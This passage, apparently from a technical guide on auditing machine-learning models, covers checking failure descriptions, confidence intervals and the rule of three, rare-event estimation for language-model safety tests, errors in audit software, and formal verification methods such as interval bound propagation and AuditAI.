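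Five people then judged 300 patches without seeing the program's answers. They agreed with each other only modestly, scoring 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The program matched their consensus on 22% of patches. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, about 18%. The result was 0.05, so the raters agreed barely more than they would by chance. Blank surfaces, which had failed the comparison with existing notes, were the only cause that people confirmed more often than chance. Three of the raters were study authors, and the two outsiders spent only about four seconds on each patch, so their consensus is a weak standard. Still, the low agreement suggests that people can't reliably see why such a model fails.

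The researchers then edited the images to try to remove the suspected causes of error. Enlarging the photo reduced errors at edges more than in comparable patches, but the researchers had changed the comparison after an earlier attempt found nothing. Enlarging did not reliably reduce errors on thin objects, and neither brightening dark areas nor adding texture to blank ones reliably helped. In the generated images, removing shiny light reduced errors most where there was the most of it. Reflections therefore seem to cause errors, even though the program failed to label them.

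Finally, the researchers trained the model further, giving extra weight to the patches with a suspected cause. Ordinary further training cut the average error from 5.1% to 4.6%. When patches labelled as edges made up 20% of the training signal, the error at edges was 2.0 percentage points higher than with extra weight on random places, and with a 5% share it was 0.5 points higher. Extra weight on blank surfaces also increased the error at 20%, but made no reliable difference at lower shares. The weighting greatly reduced the error in the chosen patches of the training photos, so the model had apparently memorised them. The test covered only one model and one set of indoor photos, but it shows that even the best-supported description of a failure can be a poor guide to fixing it.

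### Checking a description

The most important check is to test the description on data that wasn't used to find the pattern. For "often wrong at night", the auditor collects new night photos, including those the classifier gets right, and compares the error rate with that for new daytime photos. If too few matching photos exist, as happened with 44 of the students' descriptions, the description remains a guess.

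Whoever decides which photos match a description should not know which ones the classifier got wrong. If the description is "taken at night", a person who knows that the classifier mislabeled a photo taken at dusk may be tempted to count it as night, which will make the pattern look stronger than it is. Comparing how two people sort the same photos separately will also show whether the description is clear enough for users to apply.

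To test a cause, the auditor changes only the named condition. Cabrera and colleagues suggest darkening the transparent frames in a photo to see whether the program then detects the glasses. At night, cameras use longer exposures, which blur anything that moves, so the photo classifier might be failing because of blur rather than darkness. The auditor could photograph a person standing still at night with the camera on a tripod. If the classifier succeeds on that photo but fails on blurred daytime photos, "blurred photos" is the better description. An edit that makes no difference is weaker evidence, because it may not have removed the cause. An edit can also introduce new flaws, so Ali and colleagues made the same change to similar patches without the suspected cause.

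An auditor can also test the discovery method by planting a failure. For example, the auditor could replace the classifier's recorded answer with a wrong one for every photo with an umbrella, then see whether the method reports umbrellas as a problem. If it doesn't, then the lack of any report about rain is very little evidence that the classifier works well in rain.

How much checking a description needs depends on its use. A user deciding whether to accept a label at night only needs to know that errors are common then, and testing on new photos can confirm this even if blur is the real cause. An engineer trying to fix the errors needs to know the cause, because training the classifier on more sharp night photos would not address blur.

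## Measuring how often the model fails in each region

A user who reads that the photo classifier is "often wrong at night" doesn't know how often it fails. The designer counted 40 errors in 100 night photos, but another 100 photos from the same streets might have produced 33 or 46. An auditor should therefore give each region's error rate as a range.

### A range for each region

The usual choice is a 95% confidence interval. If auditors repeated the test many times with fresh photos and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true error rate. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a handbook page from the American standards institute, gives a formula known as the Wilson method, which works for almost any sample size:

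$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of photos the model got wrong, *n* is the number of photos, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the night photos, $\hat p$ is 0.4 and *n* is 100, so the formula becomes (0.4192 ± 0.0979)/1.0384, or 30.9% to 49.8%. For the 10 errors in 900 daytime photos, it gives 0.6% to 2.0%.

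If the threshold is a 10% error rate, the whole night interval is above it and the whole daytime interval is below it, so the auditor can put night in the failure region and day in the operating region. Suppose there were also 20 photos taken in fog, with 2 errors. The interval is 2.8% to 30.1%, which includes 10%, so the auditor can't put fog in either region without more photos. Quadrupling the number of photos roughly halves the width of an interval. With 160 errors in 400 night photos, the night interval would be 35.3% to 44.9%.

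Many people use a simpler formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. For the night photos it gives almost the same interval as the Wilson method, but when a model gets everything right or everything wrong, it incorrectly shows no uncertainty. The classifier got all six photos of rainy nights with a street lamp in view wrong. For these photos, the simpler formula gives an error rate of exactly 100%, while the Wilson method gives a range of 61% to 100%.

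Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked such formulas on simulated tests with known true scores. On tests with 100 questions, the simple formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), gave 95% intervals that contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson method or a Bayesian one for small tests.

All these formulas assume that the photos are independent. If the designer took ten photos on each of ten nights, mist on one night could make the model fail on all ten photos from that night. A standard correction divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of photos per night and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same night. If ρ is 0.5, the 100 photos give only about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 21% and 62%. Bowyer and colleagues found that a similar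 correction to the simple formula still gave unreliable intervals for small tests, so it is better to take photos on more nights.

### When a test finds no failures

Suppose the classifier makes no errors on 300 photos taken in snow. If its true error rate in snow is *p*, the chance of a clean result on *n* independent photos is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the test leaves possible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

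$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So 300 clean photos leave an error rate of up to about 1% possible. This shortcut, the rule of three, works for samples of more than about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised surgeons to remember it whenever they read of an operation with no complications. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models. The exact numbers are:

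| Claim, at 95% confidence | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Failure rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Failure rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The auditor has to choose the number of tests in advance. An auditor who adds tests after every failure and stops as soon as the total looks acceptable will pass bad models too often. Each combination also needs enough tests. With only eight photos for each of 125 combinations, an error rate of up to 31% is still possible in any combination where the model made no errors.

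A clean result is also poor evidence that a developer has made a rare failure rarer. Kaur considers a test of 520 harmful requests, the size of the public collection AdvBench. A model that gives harmful answers to 0.1% of such requests has a 59% chance of a clean result, and a model with half that rate has a 77% chance, so a clean result barely helps to tell them apart.

A good search can provide stronger evidence than a fixed list of questions. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a search finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. A fixed list would need about 4,400 answers without a failure to lower the odds as much, if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of questions and acceptable ones on 0.05%. But a search that finds a failure in 90% of both kinds of model provides no evidence of which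 kind is being audited. An auditor can estimate these percentages only by running the search on models whose failures are already known, such as models with planted failures.

Readers can't interpret a published failure rate of 0% without knowing the number of tests. No failures in 20 tests leaves a rate of up to 14% possible. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero or near-zero results from several AI developers and finds that their stated numbers of tests count different things. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic's number counted tasks, each of which the model could attempt 30 times. In Google's Gemini report, the model had between 5 and 30 attempts per challenge. Readers can't apply the rule of three directly to any of these numbers, because it requires independent tests. No number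 of tests without a failure can show that the rate is exactly zero, because that requires a mathematical proof covering every input in a range.

### Testing many conditions at once

Suppose an auditor checks 125 combinations of light, angle and distance to see whether the classifier does worse than usual in any of them. Each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If all the combinations are harmless, the auditor should expect about six false alarms (125 × 0.05). If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one is 99.8%.

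The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of checks. The auditor then tests each combination at the 0.04% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% but misses more real failures. Suppose there are 100 photos of each combination and the usual error rate is 5%. The correction raises the number of errors needed to report a combination from 10 to 15. If a combination has a true error rate of 12%, the chance of detecting it falls from about 77% to about 22%.

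A second sample recovers some of this loss. The auditor uses the first sample to pick out suspect regions without correcting the significance level, then tests only those regions on a second, separate sample. With ten suspect regions, the corrected level is 0.5%, and 12 errors in 100 photos from a region are enough to flag it.

The second sample also gives a less biased error rate. A combination often gets onto the list partly through bad luck, so its rate in the first sample tends to be too high. For instance, the classifier got 21 of 30 night photos with a street lamp wrong. If a program picked that group out of hundreds for its high error rate, the 70% figure is probably too high, and an interval calculated from the same 30 photos would also be misleading. The auditor should report the rate in the second sample. Once the designer has seen those results and changed the model, that sample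 is no longer independent of the model, so the next audit needs new photos.

### The mix of conditions in use

With an error rate for each region, an auditor can work out the accuracy for any mix of conditions. If $w_c$ is the share of photos in use that come from condition *c*, and $a_c$ is the accuracy there, then

$$\text{accuracy in use} = \sum_c w_c\, a_c$$

If 40% of the photos the model receives in use are night photos, instead of 10% as in the test set, accuracy falls from 95% to 0.6 × 98.9% + 0.4 × 60% = 83.3%.

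The uncertainty also grows, from about 1.1 percentage points either way to 3.9, because the night error rate now counts four times as much and comes from only 100 photos. With 500 day photos, 500 night photos and the same error rates, the uncertainty would be 1.8 points. A test set therefore doesn't have to match the mix of conditions in use as long as it has enough photos in each condition that matters, because the auditor can apply the weights afterwards.

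The designer needs data to set the weights, such as the times recorded on a sample of photos from the place of use. The night photos in the test must also resemble those in use. If the designer took them all in lit streets, reweighting won't give the right accuracy for country lanes. Reweighting also can't help with a condition missing from the test, because there is no measured accuracy to multiply by its weight.

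### Rare failures

Auditors can study a rare condition by testing it far more often than it occurs and correcting for that afterwards. This is importance sampling. If an input *x* occurs with probability *p*(*x*) in use and *q*(*x*) in the test, each failure counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) failures:

$$\hat P(\text{failure}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Here *k* is the number of tests, and *h* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

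Suppose a repaired photo classifier fails only on backlit people in fog, who appear in one photo in 1,000, and gets half of those photos wrong. Its true failure rate is 0.05%. Because random photos would rarely show such people, the auditor includes 500 photos of them in a test set of 1,000 and finds 250 failures. Each failure is weighted by the ratio of these photos' normal share to their share of the test set, 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 250 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.05%. An equally precise estimate from random sampling would require about 670,000 photos.

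Importance sampling can also produce a badly wrong estimate. The other 500 photos each have a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, so if the classifier fails on one of them, the estimate rises from 0.05% to 0.25%. The method is reliable only if the auditor tests heavily wherever failures are likely, so the auditor needs some idea of where the classifier fails.

For a language model, the rare event may be an unusual answer to an ordinary question, because such models usually generate words partly at random. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures in use by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate per query. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). At that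 volume, a failure that happened once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm each failure does.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five small open models 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each question, a program rated 1.6% of the answers as harmful. When the model answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the questions.

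The researchers estimated such rates with fewer answers by altering the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then weighting each answer by the formula above. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a hundredth of a failure. The estimates broadly matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to measure rates of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, and its accuracy is limited by that of the judging program.

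In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrain a copy of the model to produce the rare event, then sample from that copy. For events rarer than one in 10 million, in the setting that was easiest to check, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computing used for training. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, a small model, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. The largest model tested had only 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the method on hundreds of events takes a lot of computing.

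Liu and colleagues use a program that pauses the original model several times while it writes many answers, without needing a second model. At each pause, the program sorts the unfinished answers into groups by how likely they seem to end in failure. It copies answers from the rarer groups, drops some from the common ones, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. For example, it might split an unfinished answer with a weight of 0.01 into ten copies with a weight of 0.001 each. If three of those copies end in failure, they add 0.003 to the estimated failure rate. A poor sorting rule makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

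Some methods are biased. Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared several on very small models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Some often returned zero because they never found an input that triggered the failure, while another tended to estimate too high. An auditor worried about a catastrophe may reasonably prefer an overestimate.

### Forecasting from a small test

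Those methods estimate how often a model fails on a given question or a known range of inputs. A developer also wants to know how bad the worst question will be among the many that users will ask. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from the worst questions in a small test. For each question, they measure the probability that the model gives the unwanted answer. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one question in *n* reaches, they find that it roughly follows

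$$-\log_{10} Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

with *c* and *k* fitted to the ten worst questions in the test.

Suppose the worst question in 100 produces the unwanted answer once in 10,000 tries, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 1,000 tries. The left side of the equation falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. It falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions, to 2.25 for the worst in 10,000 and 1.69 for the worst in 100,000. The forecast failure rate for that last question is 10^−1.69, or about one try in 49. The developer could therefore expect a question that fails about 2% of the time, even if no bad answers appeared in the test.

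The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using Claude models current at the time. When they used a test of 900 questions to forecast the probability of a harmful output for the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions were too low 72% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer.

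The forecasts depend heavily on which ten questions are the worst, and they assume that users will ask the same kinds of question as the testers. Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each question 25 times. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of less than one in a million of giving a harmful answer, but the worst rewording raised it to 19%. A test should therefore include many wordings of each question, and a forecast for one group of users may be wrong for another.

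### Errors in the audit itself

A mistake in an audit's own software can also lead to a wrong conclusion, and confidence intervals don't account for that. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe five such mistakes they made while checking safety tests for language models. They edited the test questions and looked at how the scores changed. Changing a question's layout shouldn't affect the score much, but changing its meaning sometimes should.

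- **The edit never reached the model.** On two of the tests, the program that scored the model ignored one type of layout change every time. The unchanged score would have looked like evidence that layout didn't matter.
- **The software couldn't read the answers.** In one case it understood only 44% of a model's replies and counted the rest as wrong, so changes in the score partly reflected how readable the replies were.
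- **The scoring broke the test's own rules.** A score of 99% on a test of stereotypes looked like excellent fairness, but the software had marked the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer.
- **The error range ignored pairs.** The software treated the original and edited versions of a question as unrelated when it calculated the uncertainty.
- **The same number could mean opposite things.** One model's answers didn't change at all when the people in the questions changed. That could mean that the model was fair or that the test didn't work.

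Suppose an auditor darkens 100 photos and the photo classifier's errors rise from 20 to 30, with 12 photos newly wrong and 2 newly right. If the auditor treats the original and darkened photos as unrelated sets, the estimated increase is 10 percentage points, give or take 12, which could be chance. Comparing each photo with its own darkened version narrows the margin to 7 points, so the increase is probably not due to chance.

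Li and colleagues tested two open models on five safety tests, with 200 questions from each, and checked all ten combinations against six requirements. None could qualify as confirmed evidence, because two of the requirements were still only proposals. The study shows that these mistakes can happen but not how common they are, because it covers only the mistakes that one team noticed in its own software. The evidence on pairs is the weakest, because it consists of an argument and an older result from a model outside the main study.

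The team introduced one of the scoring mistakes while repairing the first problem. The new program looked only at the model's 50 most likely next words, which usually included neither of the two possible answers, so it gave the same default answer almost every time. The team found this only by inspecting the raw output. They recommend that auditors publish a record of every mistake they find, including how they found it, which results it affected, and the numbers before and after the repair.

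## Proving that a model stays correct within stated limits

The photo classifier could still fail at a brightness level between the ones an auditor tests, however many they test. A mathematical proof can cover every level in a range. Such a proof establishes a verified bound, which is a range of variation within which the model's answer stays correct.

Such proofs are possible because a trained network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the task in its general form. Given a network Φ, a set of inputs *X* and a set of unacceptable outputs *S*, a program called a verifier has to show that

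$$\forall x \in X:\ \Phi(x) \notin S$$

or, in words, that no input in the set leads to an unacceptable output. The verifier may find a proof, find an input that breaks the rule (a counterexample), or give up.

Verifiers often stop without an answer because the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Each unit has two modes, so 100 of them have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Verifiers for large networks usually take shortcuts that are sound, meaning that they never certify a false claim, but incomplete, meaning that they sometimes fail to certify a true one.

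### Interval bound propagation

The simplest shortcut is interval bound propagation. It starts with a range for each input, works out the range of every value in the next layer, and continues until it reaches the output.

This example uses an invented network small enough for the whole calculation to fit on a page. Its only input is *z*, the change in brightness of one photo of a person. The original photo has *z* = 0, and negative values make it darker.

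$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2z+1), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(1-z), \qquad \text{margin} = h_1 + h_2 - 1.6$$

The margin is the lead of "person" over "no person", so the label is right as long as the margin is positive. For the original photo it is 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4. The auditor wants to know how far the brightness can change, so *z* may lie anywhere between −*e* and *e*. With *e* = 0.1, the method takes three steps:

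1. 2*z* + 1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Both ends are positive, so *h*₁ has the same range.
2. 1 − *z* lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and so does *h*₂.
3. The sum is at least 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, so the margin is at least 0.1.

This proves that the label is correct for every brightness in the range. For other small values of *e*, the lower bound on the margin is (1 − 2*e*) + (1 − *e*) − 1.6 = 0.4 − 3*e*, which is positive only if *e* is below 0.133.

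The true limit is three times as large. For any *z* between −0.5 and 1, the two units sum to 2 + *z*, so the margin is exactly *z* + 0.4, and the label stays correct until *z* falls to −0.4.

| *e* | Margin, by interval bounds | True margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.85 | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| 0.4 | −0.8 to 1.6 | 0 to 0.8 |

The bounds are too wide because the method treats the two units as independent, although both depend on the same *z*. It adds the lowest *h*₁, which occurs in the darkest version of the photo, to the lowest *h*₂, which occurs in the brightest, even though no single version produces both. Wider bounds can only make the result more cautious, so a successful proof is still valid, but a failed one doesn't show that the model fails.

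For a full layer with weights *W* and constants *b*, the same calculation uses the midpoint μ and half-width *r* of each incoming range:

$$\text{ReLU}(W\mu + b - |W|r)\ \le\ h\ \le\ \text{ReLU}(W\mu + b + |W|r)$$

where |*W*| is the weights without their minus signs. Each layer takes in ranges that are already too wide and usually widens them further, so the caution builds up in deep networks.

The proof fails at *e* = 0.15, but the auditor can split the range and treat darker and brighter versions separately. In the darker half, *h*₁ is at least 0.7 and *h*₂ is at least 1, so the margin is at least 0.1. In the brighter half, the margin is at least 0.25. Because both margins are positive, the model stays correct across the whole range. Splitting takes little computation with one input, but with thousands of pixels the number of pieces soon becomes too large to check.

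Another remedy is to track how the values vary together. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses zonotopes, shapes that describe each value as a centre plus multiples of shared numbers between −1 and 1. If *z* is *e* times such a number *s*, then *h*₁ = 1 + 2*es* and *h*₂ = 1 − *es*. Their sum is 2 + *es*, so the margin can't fall below 0.4 − *e*, which gives the true limit of 0.4. The result is exact here because neither unit changes mode, but if a unit might change mode, this method also has to approximate.

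An auditor can also estimate the limit by searching for inputs where the model's answer changes. In *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020) search for the closest such input, which took less than a second per input for their models of tasks such as credit decisions. In the small network, that point is *z* = −0.4. If the proof reaches 0.133 and the search finds a change at 0.4, the true limit lies between them. Because the search may miss a closer change, it can show that a range is too wide but can't prove that a range is safe.

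### Why limits on pixels don't help users

Most proofs for image models hold only if each pixel changes by no more than a set amount. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that labels 83.5% of small pictures of everyday objects correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, a verifier proved that the label stays right if every pixel changes by up to 2 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. For another 6.6%, the verifier reached no result within 1,000 seconds. Training a network to withstand larger changes lowers its accuracy. One trained to withstand 8 steps labels only 57.2% of the pictures correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

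A limit of "2 steps out of 255" is useless to a user because the change is practically invisible, and no new photo will match a test photo that closely. Nightfall darkens a scene by much more than 8 steps. Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that turning a face 5 degrees from the camera can change the pixels greatly, though a person would hardly notice. To decide whether to rely on a model, people need limits such as a head angle or an amount of light.

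### How AuditAI works

AuditAI was an attempt to prove limits of that kind. It dates from 2021 and its image generators are old, but the problems it ran into haven't gone away. Each requirement has the form

$$F(x, y) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } x \text{ such that } q_i(x) \in S_i, \quad y = f(x)$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* is an image and *y* is the output. The function $q_i$ measures one property of the image, such as the angle of the head, and $S_i$ is the range of angles the requirement covers. The formula *F* is zero or negative when the output is acceptable.

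In the paper's example, *f* is zero or negative if it detects glasses and positive if it doesn't, $S_i$ is all angles below 30 degrees, and *F* is −*f*(*x*)*f*(*x*₀), where *x*₀ is the same face seen from the front. The product *f*(*x*)*f*(*x*₀) is positive if the two outputs agree, so the requirement is that turning the head doesn't change the answer. A model that is wrong about the front view could meet this requirement by giving the same wrong answer at the other angles. The researchers avoided this in their experiments by comparing each output with the correct label.

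The verifier then needs a link between angles and images. An image generator, a network that draws pictures from a list of numbers, can supply one. Sending a range of angles through the generator gives a range for each pixel, and those ranges can be sent through the classifier. But because the ranges let every pixel vary independently, they include countless images that aren't turned faces. The proof might then succeed only up to 1 degree, which would be of little use.

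AuditAI uses an encoder to turn the photo into a list of numbers, and both the generator and the classifier work from that list instead of the pixels. Ideally, one number or a small group controls the angle of the head and another controls the brightness. The proof varies the chosen number by up to *e*, holds the rest fixed, and calculates the resulting ranges through the classifier's five layers. The bounds are much tighter than they would be with pixels, but the designer has to build the classifier on top of the encoder, so an auditor can't apply the method from outside to a finished model.

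The training minimises the sum of three penalties, with γ and δ as weights:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \gamma L_{\text{spec}} + \delta L_{\text{gen}}$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary penalty for wrong labels, and $L_{\text{gen}}$ trains the generator. $L_{\text{spec}}$ makes the classifier easier to verify by applying the ordinary penalty to the worst outputs the bounds allow, with the lowest score for the correct label and the highest for every other label.

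Suppose the photo classifier gives "person" a score of 2 and "no person" a score of 1. The standard formula turns this into a 73% probability for "person" and a penalty of 0.31. If the bounds allow "person" to drop to 1 and "no person" to rise to 2, the worst case has a probability of 27% and a penalty of 1.31. The training then keeps widening the margin, even though the label is already right. (AuditAI calculates the bounds with CROWN-IBP, a tighter relative of interval bound propagation.)

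Finally, the user receives a sheet with one range for each requirement. If $z_n$ is the number for the property in training photo *n*, the paper's formula for the range simplifies to

$$\bar z \pm (e + \sigma)$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of these numbers and σ is their standard deviation. The sheet also lists the proven error for several values of *e*. Before relying on the model for a new photo, the user runs the encoder and checks that the number falls within the range.

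### What AuditAI proved about chest X-rays

The researchers trained classifiers on CheXpert, a collection of about 200,000 chest X-rays, to recognise three conditions. The table shows the proven error, which is the share of test images for which the method could not prove that the answer stays correct. The true worst-case error may be lower. The variation is relative to a reference amount that the paper calls nominal, and the researchers trained a separate classifier for each amount of variation.

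| Variation allowed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 2% | 12% | 24% | 43% | 51% |
| Oedema (excess fluid) | 3% | 14% | 22% | 41% | 55% |
| Fracture | 4% | 14% | 22% | 42% | 52% |

A hospital couldn't easily apply these limits, because they aren't stated in terms of anything like exposure or the patient's position. The tests on faces did vary a named property, pose, with a proven error of 20% at half the nominal variation. But the paper gives the variation in the generator's units, so a user couldn't tell which head angles the 20% applies to.

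The researchers tested how realistic the varied X-rays were by showing workers on Mechanical Turk pairs of one real and one generated image, for two seconds each, and asking which was real. Up to half the nominal variation, the workers did about as well as guessing. At twice the nominal variation, they were right more than 70% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the sheet should leave such ranges out. These workers could judge whether a picture looked like an X-ray, but probably not whether it showed pneumonia. An existing pneumonia classifier agreed with the intended diagnosis on 84% of generated images at half the nominal variation and 75% at the full amount. Some of the "pneumonia" images in the higher range may therefore not have shown pneumonia, in which case a proof that a model stays correct on them would mean little.

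The researchers also tested the classifiers trained at half the nominal variation on 5,000 X-rays from another collection, published by the US National Institutes of Health. Accuracy was 84% for pneumonia and 86% for oedema, compared with 80% and 81% for classifiers trained to withstand pixel changes. Each figure has a margin of error of 3 to 5 points, so the differences could be due to chance. The pneumonia classifier's ordinary error on the new images was 16%, above the proven worst case of 12%. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covered only variations of the CheXpert test images, but it shows that a verified bound may not hold for images from another source.

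This was a chance to test the limits sheet, but the reported results combine all 5,000 images, whether or not they fell within the range. If accuracy had been clearly higher inside the range than outside, users would have had a reason to rely on the check.

One of the paper's headline figures is also misleading. The introduction reports that, on photos of 100 kinds of object, AuditAI tolerated 25% larger pixel changes than the older approach "for the same overall verified accuracy of 88%", but the results table gives 0.88 as the verified error. The table must be right, because a separate table lists an error of 89% at the full nominal variation. The method therefore proved about 12% of the images correct at that setting, not 88%. The results section and a later article by Bharadhwaj for NVIDIA, where the team did the work, also put the advantage at 20% rather than 25%.

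### From the proof to the limits sheet

Each proof covers one photo and variations of it, but the sheet replaces these separate ranges with a single range, and the proofs don't hold for all of it. Suppose three training photos have brightness numbers of −2, 0 and 2, and each proof holds within 0.5 of its photo's number. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.63, so the sheet gives a range of −2.13 to 2.13. A new photo with a brightness of 1 passes the check even though no proof covers values between 0.5 and 1.5. The check also fails a version of the first photo at −2.4, which is within that photo's proven range of −2.5 to −1.5.

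No proof covers a new photo, even one with a brightness of exactly 0. The proof for the second training photo held every other number fixed, so it covers only that scene in different light. A photo of another person in another street has different numbers throughout. The formula also averages over all training photos, including any for which the proof failed.

The auditor could instead run the proof on each new photo as it arrives. That would show whether the answer is stable, but not whether it is right, because nobody has labelled the new photo. *Differential Zonotopes* covers proofs of global robustness, which aim to cover more than the inputs near individual examples. Those proofs would not show that the answers are right either, because a model can be stable and wrong everywhere.

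The guarantee also depends on the encoder and the generator. The proof is about numbers, so people have to trust that "brightness" in the list corresponds to brightness in the world. If the encoder gives a dark photo a high brightness value, the photo passes the check. If the generator can't produce fog, no number represents fog, and the sheet can't include a warning about it. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the generator limits how far people can interpret the results. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which also puts generators into formal requirements, notes that a failed proof may be the fault of either the classifier or the generator. Someone has to check whether the counterexample shows a plausible person at dusk, which means the classifier is at fault, or a smear, which means the generator is.

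The researchers partially checked the certificates by changing the brightness of real photos directly and testing whether small pixel changes could still alter the model's answer. Of 1,000 certified images, 96 were vulnerable at a quarter of the nominal variation. They regard this as evidence that the certificates are reliable. But they identified the vulnerable images with CROWN-IBP, a conservative method, so the true number may be lower. Either way, a certified image may still be vulnerable to kinds of change that the certificate doesn't cover.

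It is best to treat a sheet like AuditAI's as a hypothesis about where the model works. The auditor can test it by photographing scenes at measured light levels, seeing whether the brightness number rises and falls with them, and then counting the errors on fresh, labelled photos that pass the check. The sheet should report that error rate separately from the share of test photos with a proof, because only the measured rate applies to the photos a user will submit.

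### A certificate that could not fail

A valid proof can also establish something nobody needs. In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) studied programs that use brain signals to identify which of four movements a person is imagining. The main one, EEGNet, is a network with only 2,484 parameters. On recordings from nine people, it was right 59.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The certificate used a number *L*, calculated from the network's weights. If the signal changes by at most ε, the output changes by at most *L*ε. Bindra then used an attack that searches for the most damaging change of a given size.

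| Largest change to the signal (ε) | Certificate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Passed | 59.4% |
| 0.25 | Passed | 33.7% |
| 0.5 | Passed | 17.2% |
| 1.0 | Passed | 3.0% |

The paper's summary reports a loss of up to 25.7%, which is the drop in accuracy in percentage points for a change of 0.25. The larger changes lowered accuracy by 42 and 56 points. Strong random noise also lowered it by 31 points, without an attacker.

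The certificate was bound to pass every time, because if *L* is correct, the output can't move further than *L*ε, whether or not the answer changes. If the right answer leads by 2 and the certificate allows the outputs to move by 50, the answer can flip even though the certificate is true. Bindra also applied a stricter test, which requires the lead to be larger than about √2 × *L*ε. No recording passed it for any input change above zero. From that result, a regulator would have seen that none of the answers was proven to stay the same.

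The study is therefore weaker evidence against proofs in general than its title suggests. Interval bound propagation, as in the brightness example, bounds the margin itself, so a positive result means that the label stays right. But a buyer can't tell from the word "certified" alone which kind of proof was used, and should ask whether it shows that the label stays right or only limits how far the outputs move.

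### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have improved a great deal since AuditAI. At the July 2026 competition, the organisers ran 13 verifiers on 3,373 tasks in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, found a proof or a counterexample for 3,164 tasks (94%). Vibecheck, which its two developers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool, came second. The table shows the winner's results on some of the tasks.

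| Task | Parameters | What may vary | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | Five flight measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photo classifier VGG16 | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
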